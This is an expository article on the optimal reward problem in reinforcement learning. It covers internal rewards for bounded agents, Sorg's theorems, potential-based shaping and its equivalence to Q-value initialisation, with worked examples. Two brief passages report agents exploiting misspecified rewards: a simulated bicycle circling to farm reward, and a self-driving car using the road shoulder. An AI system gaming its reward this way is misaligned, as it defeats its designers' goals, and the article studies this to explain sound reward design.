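# Internal rewards that compensate for the limits of bounded agents

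## Bounded agents and the two jobs of a reward function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs, called agents, learn by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. The designer usually defines a measure of success and uses it as the agent's reward. An agent with unlimited computation could not do better with any other reward. But real agents plan only so far ahead, work from faulty models and have little memory, so a different reward can make them score higher on the designer's measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto posed the search for such a reward as a formal problem in 2009, though people had been adding curiosity and subgoals to their agents' rewards for decades.

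### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

Chess supplies an example for most of the vocabulary. The state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the return as the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, each one shrunk according to how far off it lies:

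$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state under a given policy (in chess, roughly how promising a position is), and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

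Some agents choose their actions with a model, meaning a set of predictions about which state will follow each action. The agent can learn one by counting: if it has taken an action ten times in some state and landed in a particular next state seven times, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.7. Look-ahead planning then works through the possible futures as a tree. With T̂ for the learned model and H for the number of steps considered, a planner can score each action a in state s by

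$$Q_H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{H-1}(s',a')\Bigr], \qquad Q_0 = 0.$$

An action's score is the average, over the predicted next states, of the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best action available in that state with one step fewer to go. H is the planning depth. Setting Q₀ = 0 means that the agent ignores everything beyond the last step, which causes many problems.

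Q-learning does without a model. The agent keeps a table of estimated returns Q(s, a), one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it nudges the relevant entry towards what has just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr)$$

With a learning rate α of 0.1, the new entry is 90% old estimate and 10% new evidence. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. Each step takes almost no computation, but learning is slow because the effect of a distant reward spreads back through the table one entry at a time.

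Both methods have difficulty when the agent can't observe the full state. Murphy points out that in a maze, the same view of a door may occur in several places that each require a different action. The complete remedy is a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world based on all the agent's past observations and actions. An optimal policy needs only the belief state, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable".

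### Judging behaviour and guiding it

The reward function R in the formulas above guides the agent's behavior. The designer also uses a reward function to judge afterwards whether the agent did well. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, starts from the observation that standard practice uses a single function for both jobs and so assumes, usually without argument, that the agent's goals should match the designer's. When the jobs are given to separate functions, the one used to judge the agent is called the objective reward, and the one that guides it is called the internal reward.

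In Sorg's example, a designer wants a chess program to win as often as possible. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing express this goal exactly, but they arrive only once per game, so planning for them takes a lot of computation and learning from them is hard. Also rewarding the agent for taking the opponent's queen may help, even though the designer has no interest in queens.

Suppose a look-ahead planner for chess searches four moves deep and is rewarded only for the result of the game. In almost every opening position, no line of four moves reaches the end of the game, so every action scores zero, and a planner that breaks ties at random will move at random. A bonus for capturing the queen gives some of those lines a positive score, but if the bonus is too large, the agent will take the queen even when that loses the game. The right size depends on the agent, and a program that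 could search to the end of the game would need no bonus.

Sorg argues that the component that turns sensor readings into a reward is as much a part of an agent's design as its planner, because someone has to program it and an outside critic who hands out scores hardly ever exists. This answers the objection that a reward belongs to the task, so a designer who alters it has changed the problem. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as the designer of animals. Reproductive fitness is the measure of success, and the reward signals that evolution has built into the brain guide behavior. They cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

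Sorg borrows an explanation from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels for why evolution would build in anything other than a direct concern with fitness. They considered why people still fear a snake after learning that it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and a mistake could kill them, so fearing all snakes serves them better than trying to fear only the dangerous ones. The example illustrates how a preference can make up for a missing skill, but it is weak evidence because it explains a familiar fact after the event.

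### The optimal reward problem

Sorg writes the designer's task as

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\bigr].$$

Here G(R) is the agent G with internal reward R, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is what happens when that agent acts in the environment M. The outcome is a history h, the full sequence of observations and actions. R_O is the objective reward, and U combines it over the history, for instance as a total or an average per step. The formula selects, from the set 𝓡 of candidate rewards, the one with which this agent is expected to earn the most objective reward in this environment.

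The search varies R, which appears only to the right of the bar, where it shapes the agent's behaviour. The score on the left always uses R_O. An agent that collects a lot of internal reward but achieves nothing the designer values therefore gets a low score, and the search discards its reward function.

The most direct way to solve the problem is brute force. The designer runs the agent with a candidate reward, adds up the objective reward it earns, repeats this until the average settles, and then moves on to the next candidate. The set of all functions from histories to numbers is far too large to search this way, so Sorg searches restricted sets, typically the possible weightings of a few features. One feature might record whether the agent has just eaten, and another how long ago it last tried the current action. If the set includes the objective reward, the best candidate cannot do worse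 than standard practice, although a real search only approximates the best candidate.

The environment M can stand for a whole distribution of environments. Singh and colleagues look for the reward that does best on average over such a distribution, and Sorg notes that this is equivalent to using a single environment that begins with a random draw. The designer's objective may also depend on facts the agent cannot observe, in which case it could not serve as the agent's reward.

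Designers often split the two jobs in a mild way. They train Q-learning agents on discounted reward, because the algorithm needs discounting to converge in many environments, and then judge them on the undiscounted total. More deliberate changes to the reward are of two kinds. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in some function of the state and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A policy-changing reward has a different optimal policy from the objective reward. An agent that maximised it perfectly would generally do worse on the objective reward, so such a reward makes sense only for an agent that will maximise it imperfectly.

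### Bounded agents and mitigation

A bounded agent is one whose computation, model, senses, memory or lifetime keeps it from behaving optimally. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, connected such limits to the choice of reward. Sorg's dissertation reduces their scheme to four agents, each the best of its kind, and all four are evaluated by the objective reward.

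| | Limited agent | Unlimited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the objective reward | A: the best agent that a conventional designer can build | B: the best agent possible in principle with the objective reward |
| Uses an optimised reward | C: the best agent that a designer can build when free to choose the reward too | D: the best agent possible in principle with any reward |

The gap between A and B is the objective reward lost because of the agent's limits. Mitigation means closing part of that gap by changing the internal reward, which moves the agent from A to C. For example, if A earns 2 points, B earns 10 and C earns 7, the new reward has recovered 5 of the 8 lost points. B and D always earn the same objective reward, since no agent can earn more than B.

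Sorg defines the unlimited set as all possible rules for choosing an action from a history of observations. Agent B is therefore unlimited only in how it chooses actions. It has the same sensors and the same number of time steps as agent A, but it draws every useful inference from its observations and uses its time perfectly. This keeps the comparison fair, because no reward could give an agent sensors it lacks.

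Sorg and colleagues do not build A and C in full in their experiments, because finding the best limited agent means tuning every setting at once, which is seldom feasible. They instead fix the settings at values typical in practice and vary only the reward. They concede that a better-tuned conventional agent would give a truer measure of the gap. This is a real weakness, because if the agent is poorly tuned, a different learning rate or a little more random exploration might have produced some of the same gains as the new reward. The comparison still shows that the reward helped the agent tested, but not whether changing the reward was the best way to help it.

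Four limits account for most of the research, and each suggests its own repair:

- When the planning depth is too short to reach any objective reward, an internal reward can put something worth pursuing within reach of the search.
- When the model is wrong, a model-error penalty can keep the agent out of the situations that it predicts badly.
- When the agent cannot observe or remember enough, a recency bonus, which pays for actions not taken lately in the current situation, can act as a crude memory and send it to places it has not checked for a while.
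- When the lifetime is short, the reward can speed up exploration, or point the agent at a modest goal that it has time to master instead of a richer one that it has not.

### A known objective and a weak agent

All of this assumes that the designer knows what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the contrasting case where the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving and punished for crashing, and that drives along the shoulder because the reward doesn't penalise doing so. The car pursues its stated goal well, but the goal is wrong. Sorg sets this problem aside and takes the objective as given, so that any failure is due to the agent's limitations.

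In both situations the agent maximises something other than what the designer values, but a designer who solves the optimal reward problem departs from the objective on purpose and can check the result against it. That check covers only the agent and environment the designer tested. A bonus for captures that helps a program searching four moves ahead could well harm one that searches twenty, so the designer would have to test it again.

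### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every environment that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but its assumptions about the agent tend to limit its use. Sorg observed in 2011 that the known guarantees for exploration rewards assumed an agent with enough computing power to find the best policy for whatever reward it had, which many bounded agents lack.

Controlled experiments can study bounded agents directly. The experimenter varies one limit, such as planning depth, and holds everything else fixed. In a small enough world, the experimenter can also calculate what an unlimited agent would earn, then measure how far the bounded agent falls short and how much of that gap an internal reward closes. The size of these effects may not carry over to a larger world.

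In both cases a person usually had a hunch about which reward would help. An automated search relies less on such hunches, so if searches in unrelated settings repeatedly find something like curiosity, that suggests the reward meets a common need. But a search can only return rewards from its candidate set, and a set with many novelty features will tend to produce rewards that favor novelty.

Experiments with large systems test whether a changed reward still helps when the agent is a big neural network and the task is hard, but they are much worse at showing why it helps. Such a system has several limits at once, and nobody can run a version without those limits for comparison, so a higher score may be due to faster learning as easily as to the reward compensating for shallow planning.

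## What a changed reward can and cannot repair in principle

### The guarantee and what it assumes

The simplest proof about internal rewards takes one line. Write J(R) for the objective reward that a given agent can expect to earn in a given environment when R is its internal reward. The best candidate R\* has, by definition, the highest J in the candidate set 𝓡. So if the objective reward R_O is in that set,

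$$J(R^*) \ge J(R_O).$$

Sorg notes that this requires almost nothing of the agent. It holds even if the agent discounts its rewards and the designer doesn't. The designer can always meet the one condition by including R_O among the candidates.

But the inequality does not account for the effort of finding R\*. A grid search reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 312,130 combinations of reward weights and other settings, such as learning rates, in each of two environments. Although each weight could take only seven values, the search required about 94 million simulated lifetimes per environment, 300 for each combination.

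Noise is another problem, because a search can only estimate J by running the agent. The candidate with the best measured average may owe its score to luck and could even be worse than R_O. If 312,130 candidates were all equally good, chance alone would put the top average roughly four and a half standard errors above its true value. A designer can correct for this by running the top candidate and R_O again on fresh lifetimes.

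### Why an unlimited agent gains nothing

We can rank the four agents in the earlier table by similar reasoning. The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset. Agent A (limited, with the objective reward) therefore can't beat B (unlimited, with the objective reward) or C (limited, with an optimised reward), and neither B nor C can beat D (unlimited, with an optimised reward).

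B and D are equal, because B's designer already chooses from every possible rule for acting, including whichever rule D follows. The full ranking is

$$A \le C \le B = D.$$

In 2010, Sorg and colleagues offered the equality only as a conjecture. They also seem to have named the wrong pair of agents. They equated the limited agent with the unlimited agent when both have optimised rewards, but their reason applies to the two unlimited agents. In a dissertation a year later, Sorg named the right pair and stated the equality as a result rather than a conjecture.

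An agent needs more than unlimited computation to count as "unlimited" here. A perfect planner with unlimited computation that discounts future rewards may take a small reward now over a larger one much later. If its designer doesn't discount future rewards, a different reward could correct that choice, so the planner doesn't count as agent B.

A changed reward can recover less as the agents that a designer can build get closer to B. It also cannot help an agent that doesn't respond to rewards, such as a planner with a planning depth of zero, which acts at random.

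The ranking allows C and A to be equal, so it doesn't show that C ever beats A. Sorg concedes that a gain isn't obvious in advance, since an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others. The 2010 paper's longer ranking, which includes untuned agents, also doesn't show whether changing the reward helps more than tuning the other settings.

### A reward that overrides a wrong model

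Theorem 5.3 in Sorg's dissertation shows how much a reward can do for a planner that looks ahead without limit but uses a model T that may be wrong in any way. The planner assigns a score Q(o, a) to each action a in observation o, then picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\tau Q(o,a)}$, where a larger τ means a stronger preference for high scores. By choosing the scores, a designer can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

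Suppose the designer wants the scores C(o, a). The planner's own scores satisfy the planning equation

$$Q(o,a) = R(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(o',a').$$

Putting C in place of Q and solving for the reward gives

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{a'} C(o',a').$$

The reward equals the wanted score, C, minus the future value that the model will predict. The planner adds that value back, so C solves the planning equation. With finitely many observations and actions and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the planner must arrive at C.

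Suppose a world has one state, which never changes in the model. Let γ be 0.9, and let the wanted scores be 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The best wanted score is 1, so the formula subtracts 0.9 from each and gives rewards of 0.1 and −0.9. The planner then computes a score of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 for taking the first action forever, and −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0 for taking the second action once and the first from then on. These match the wanted scores, and with τ = 1 the agent takes the first action about 73% of the time.

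Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the second action leads to a treasure room, where the best wanted score is 5. The formula changes the second reward to 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5. The planner adds 4.5 for the imaginary treasure and gets 0 again. Sorg also tried learning such rewards for a planner whose model left out the walls of its maze. The agent eventually behaved optimally, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model.

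### The price of overriding the model

The designer must already know the wanted scores to use the formula, but finding good scores was the original problem. The reward also cancels everything the look-ahead contributes, so it becomes a way to store the policy. Sorg gives a simpler example, in which the reward is 0 for the wanted action and −1 for every other action. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring action will then take the wanted action at any planning depth of one or more, whatever its model predicts.

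The rewards from Theorem 5.3 are more fragile, because the designer calculates them for one model. Suppose the agent in the one-state world has rewards of 0.1 and −0.9, and later comes to believe in the treasure room. Its score for the second action becomes −0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.6, so the agent now prefers the action that the designer wanted it to avoid. An agent that keeps learning its model would need a reward that changes as the model changes.

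A table of rewards over current observations also cannot supply memory. It gives an agent the same rewards at every identical-looking door in a maze, and Sorg's agents with such tables did poorly when they couldn't see where their food was. The theorem extends to rewards that depend on the whole history, but the reward function must then supply the memory. Sorg acknowledges that a designer could move all of an agent's computation into its reward function this way, and that the dissertation doesn't account for the computation needed to produce the reward.

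That computation matters because some tasks need more than a tight limit allows. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies under two time limits, one larger than the other by more than a logarithmic factor. It proves that on some tasks, every policy within the smaller limit falls arbitrarily far short of the best policy. An agent and its reward function together form one policy, so if the two together must run within the smaller limit, no reward can close the gap on such a task, however much computation went into finding the reward beforehand. The theorem also limits the length of the policy's program, which rules out storing a huge table of answers instead.

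### Why not search for the policy directly?

If a reward can end up storing a policy, a designer might do better to search directly for the best policy the machine can run. Russell and Subramanian made a similar proposal in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They objected that no real system can achieve perfect rationality, the traditional ideal in artificial intelligence, and replaced it with bounded optimality. Roughly, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best possible given its machine and task environment.

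Every reward-maximising agent that a machine can run is one of the programs it can run, so the best of those programs must do at least as well as the best reward-maximising agent. Sorg accepts this but gives two reasons for searching over rewards anyway.

By Theorem 5.3, for any policy there is a reward that makes a suitable planner follow it, so a designer who searches over rewards can still reach every behaviour. This guarantee is weak, because in the worst case the designer stores the whole policy in the reward and the agent must still run a planner.

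Sorg's second reason is that rewards are convenient to search over. A designer can use a reward to set only a goal, to dictate each action, or to do something in between. Rewards may also carry over better to new environments, since they affect behaviour through the agent's model, which changes with the environment. But the agent has to plan or learn before a reward has any effect, whereas it can apply a ready-made policy at once.

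Searching directly for the best program is also difficult. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a class of architectures for which a designer can find the best configuration efficiently, but Das, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that designers typically won't be able to do this because the design problem is itself intractable. Das still considers bounded optimality the right goal. If designers can't find the best program, the kind of search they use to find a good one matters more.

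In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues compared the two approaches in small grid worlds. They trained a neural network to produce rewards that would help an agent starting from scratch earn as much objective reward as possible over its lifetime. They also trained policies directly with two existing methods, MAML and RL². Policies trained with MAML adapt to a new task after a few updates, while those trained with RL² adapt using a memory of the agent's whole lifetime.

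On tasks like those in training, RL² did better than the learned reward. RL² started with a policy that could already move around, while each agent with the learned reward began by acting at random, though these agents eventually came close to RL². When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, new agents still learned well from the reward, but the policies from both rival methods did poorly. The reward also helped agents that had four additional diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning, which was not used to train the reward.

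This supports Sorg's second reason, but only for some rewards. Zheng and colleagues explain that their reward depends on how the agent's state changes, not on which action it took. A reward built with Theorem 5.3 assigns a number to each action, so swapping the actions would ruin it just as it ruins a policy. Zheng and colleagues' reward network needed the agent's lifetime history as input to perform well, which means that much of the memory was in the reward.

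### Paying for the search

The discussion so far ignores the computing time needed to find a better reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) use "weak mitigation" for cases where a better reward merely exists. Strong mitigation requires that an agent do better by spending part of its limited computing time finding a reward than by spending all of it pursuing the objective reward.

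The design nests one search inside another. The outer program, the critic, chooses an internal reward and judges it by the objective reward that follows. The inner program, the actor, plans its actions using that internal reward. Some critics pick from a finite list of rewards, and others gradually adjust the weights in a reward formula. A critic that works from a list has to keep each reward for a while before judging it, because the reward's effects take time to appear and the previous reward may have left the actor in a bad position.

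Both kinds of agent had the same limit on processor time per decision, so a nested agent usually had to plan less deeply to leave time for its critic. In the smallest test, an agent in a 5 × 3 grid could eat food worth 0.01 that never ran out, or look for food worth 1 that moved after each meal. Planning depth ranged from 3 to 11, and the scores covered 20,000 steps, including the time the critics spent learning. The other tests used planners that simulate a limited number of possible futures.

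| Test | When the planner had a model from the start | When the planner learned its model |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid with food | Nested agent better below about 0.22 ms per decision | No separate test |
| Larger grid with pits | Nested agent better below about 8 ms | Nested agent better at every setting tried |
| Grid with dark rooms that the model misrepresents | Nested agent better below about 2 ms | Nested agent better at every setting tried |
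| Taxi collecting and delivering a passenger | Nested agent better below about 4 ms | Nested agent did poorly |

The exact times depend on the 2012 hardware and code, but the pattern fits the ranking of the four agents. In the small grid, a conventional planner with depth 11 already acted optimally, so time spent on a critic was wasted.

The taxi result in the table depended on a critic that chose a different reward for each situation, in effect setting the taxi one subgoal after another. A critic that searched for a single reward for all situations did badly. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives a related example in which the best reward changes as the agent learns. The designer first penalises the worst action, then adds a penalty for the second worst once the agent has stopped taking the worst.

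Bratman and colleagues also tested agents on the board game Othello, using 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 boards and a fixed opponent. The critic learned how much to reward the actor for holding each square. With the deepest search and the most simulated futures, the nested agent needed nearly twice as much time per move as the conventional agent with the same settings. It still performed better when both had equal time, because it played better with a shallower search and fewer simulations. Each agent played 12 runs of 30,000 games.

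These results answer the complaint that finding a reward must take more effort than it is worth. They answer Russell and Subramanian less convincingly, because the conventional agents put all their time into planning and none into learning a better policy directly. Also, the critics' rewards in the small grid were based partly on the distance to the valuable food, and those in Othello let the agent learn which squares are worth holding. A conventional agent that used the same information to estimate the value of positions might have closed much of the gap.

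## Proofs about rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

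Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal that gives a reward of 100. Every move except the one that reaches the goal loses 1 point, and a move forward also earns a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that paces back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 points whenever the agent steps back fixes this, because the pair of moves then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

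### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the objective reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The same policies are optimal with and without this addition. Porteus had published this half of the result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

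To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses along any sequence of states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero as T grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent does not control its starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

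Tasks that end need one more condition, because the last term no longer shrinks to zero. Designers usually set the potential of every end state to zero. Otherwise, the agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

An agent can still collect shaping reward without moving. Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, and γ is 0.99. A bicycle that stays 100 metres away forever gets −99 + 100 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. But a bicycle that rides to the goal also gets a discounted total of 100 in shaping reward, so standing still brings no advantage.

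Klassen points out that the theorem also applies to near-optimal policies, since shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return. If a policy's shaped return is within 0.1 of the best possible, its objective return is also within 0.1 of the best possible.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus may make the agent's best policy a bad one "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns that people often read too much into this result. The converse means that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment, but a particular bonus may be harmless in the designer's own. For example, a penalty on an action that is already the worst available leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the same penalty could do harm in an environment where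 that action is the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, but a designer needs to know a good deal about the task to use the additional ones.

Many rewards in use are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), in which language models write the reward functions, acknowledges that its own rewards lack this guarantee. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route the agent prefers.

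### A head start for learners

For a Q-learning agent, shaping has the same effect as changing its starting estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with a table Q to one that receives only the objective reward and starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

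Each Q-learning update moves an entry by the learning rate times an error, the new evidence minus the old estimate. For the shaped learner, the error is the left side of

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a) = r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\bigr]-\bigl[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\bigr].$$

The right side is the error for the other learner, so both tables change by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at Φ(s) as long as the learners have the same experiences. That gap is equal for all actions in a state, so it does not affect which action has the highest entry. The two learners behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on differences between entries, including the usual one for Q-learning.

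The equivalence shows how a potential that looks harmless can slow learning. If every state except the goal has a potential of −10, the potential gives no information about where to go, and the unshaped twin starts with −10 in every entry. With γ = 0.9, when the twin tries an action that gives no reward, the update moves its entry toward 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The entry rises, so the agent keeps preferring that action. With a potential of +10, the update moves the entry down toward 9, and the agent tries a different action. Wiewiora cites results that starting values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. High starting values keep the growth polynomial when actions have predictable effects.

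Wiewiora concludes that designers who store values in a table should set its initial entries instead of using shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma notes that the proof does not automatically extend to neural networks, because changing one estimate in a network also changes others.

### Leaf evaluation for planners

A version of the equivalence also holds for planners. Since Shannon's work on computer chess in 1950, programmers have added leaf evaluations to planners to estimate the reward beyond the end of the planning tree. If a planner looks H steps ahead and L is the leaf evaluation, it scores a path ending in state s_H by adding γᴴL(s_H) to the path's discounted rewards.

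Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that using L as a potential does the same job. The telescoping sum now stops after H steps, so the path's return with shaping is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^tR_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma^HL(s_H)-L(s_0).$$

This is the return with leaf evaluation minus L(s₀). All the paths in a planning tree start from the current state, so every path loses the same amount and the planner makes the same choice as it would with leaf evaluation. The leaf-evaluation term vanishes for an agent that plans forever, so shaping doesn't change that agent's choices. When an agent stops planning early, all the benefit of shaping comes from this term.

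Take an agent with γ = 0.9 that can leave at once for a reward of 0.5, or walk three steps and receive 1 on the third. The walk is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so it is the better choice. But a planner that looks one step ahead sees 0.5 for leaving and 0 for walking, and it leaves. Now use the true value of each state as its potential:

| Action | Objective reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
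|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.81 = −0.31 |
| First step of the walk | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Second step | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Third step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

The same planner now compares −0.31 with 0 and walks. With leaf evaluation instead of shaping, it would compare 0.5 with 0.81. Each of these values is higher than its shaped counterpart by 0.81, the potential of the starting state.

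If the potentials are the true values, the best action has a shaped reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one. When outcomes are uncertain, this holds only on average. The agent therefore never has to look more than one step ahead, but the designer must already know the answer, as with the rewards from Sorg's Theorem 5.3. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write computer-checked proofs. Nobody knows the true values there, so the paper treats a potential built from them as an ideal to imitate and claims no formal guarantee.

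Approximate values can be enough. In the example, the planner walks if the state after the first step has a potential above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, even though the true value is 0.9. Ng and colleagues also used rough estimates in their experiments. For a grid where an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, they estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

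### Two paths between the same states

Sorg and colleagues also proved that general rewards can express preferences that no potential can. Suppose one path runs from s₁ through s₂ to s₃, and another runs from s₁ through s₄ to s₃. Neither earns any objective reward. With potential L, the return of both paths is

$$\gamma^2L(s_3)-L(s_1).$$

The middle state no longer appears, so a planner that looks two steps ahead is indifferent between the paths whatever L is. An unrestricted reward can subtract a point for entering s₄ without adding it back later, which makes the planner prefer the path through s₂. A designer might want this if the agent's model is unreliable around s₄. The restriction depends on planning depth, because a one-step planner's lookahead ends at s₂ or s₄, and a potential can then make it prefer one over the other.

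The difference determines which planning errors shaping can correct. If a planner has a correct model and averages over every possible next state, its only error is stopping too early. True values at the leaves correct that error completely, so no other reward can do better.

Practical planners make further errors because they cannot consider every possible next state. One method, Sparse Sampling, draws a few next states at random for each action. Its estimates are therefore noisy, and taking the highest of them makes a state look better than it is. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the planner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Three times out of four, the higher estimate is 1, so the planner values the state at 0.5 on average. Another method, UCT, simulates complete paths and gradually shifts towards the better actions. Its early simulations include many poor actions,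 which lower its estimates of good states.

These errors arise throughout the planning tree, while a potential acts only at the leaves. A designer can offset some of the damage by distorting the leaf values, but an unrestricted reward can correct for an error at the step where it occurs. Sorg and colleagues expected unrestricted rewards to do better with both methods and tested this in a marble maze and in Othello.

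A wrong model can also prevent shaping from correcting an error. If the model predicts that two actions lead to the same next state when they actually lead to different ones, shaping adds the same amount to both. A reward that depends on the action can add a different amount to each.

### Does the guarantee help a bounded agent?

Potential-based shaping has the advantage of staying safe as the agent improves, whereas a reward that changes the best policy may become harmful. An agent that gets closer to maximising its shaped internal reward also gets closer to the designer's optimum, even if the potential is poorly chosen. Bahrpeyma describes experiments by Forbes and colleagues in which agents with ordinary curiosity bonuses settled on suboptimal policies in grid worlds with rare rewards.

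However, a bounded agent may never get near the policy that the theorem preserves. We can show this by adding a cupboard to the example of the three-step walk. The cupboard has no reward and no exit, but the designer mistakenly gives it a potential of 2. The shaped reward for entering is 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 = 0.99, so the one-step planner, which considers only the next reward, enters and never earns any of the original reward. Without shaping, it would have left with 0.5. An unlimited planner avoids the cupboard because it also counts the shaped reward for staying there, which is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at every step. Those later penalties bring the total for entering down to −0.81, which is worse than either alternative.

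Sorg objects more generally that designers define shaping rewards without considering the agent, and that for some agents even the best shaping reward is worse than an unrestricted one. Results from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are very rare, provide some support. Forbes and colleagues developed several ways to alter a curiosity bonus so that it preserves the optimal policy. According to Bahrpeyma, the earlier ones did no better in this game than exploration without shaping, so the agent lost the benefit of its curiosity. A later method, which adjusts the bonus using the agent's own value estimates, kept the benefit.

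Shaping can also make learning worse, even when it preserves the optimal policy. *RECREG* (2026), which studies agents with safety rules, tried an automatically computed potential in a small grid world. One learning algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy, and another collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. This was a single environment, and a different potential might have worked.

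The guarantee is therefore most useful to a designer who expects to upgrade the agent or can't test it thoroughly. If the agent won't be upgraded and the designer can measure its objective reward in the environment where it will work, that measurement is better evidence than a theorem about an agent with no limits.

### When shaping speeds up learning

The shaping theorem addresses whether the optimal policy is preserved, not whether an agent finds it sooner. Proofs about speed need additional assumptions about how the agent learns.

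*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* analyses a chain of states described by two lengths, n₁ and n₂. An agent with only the objective reward needs at least 2ⁿ¹ − 1 steps on average. With an exploration bonus, it needs n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) steps, and with both the bonus and a learned shaping reward, at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If both lengths are 20, these are about a million, 840 and 42 steps. With the shaping reward alone, the agent becomes optimal as soon as it has reached the goal once, but it must find the goal by chance the first time.

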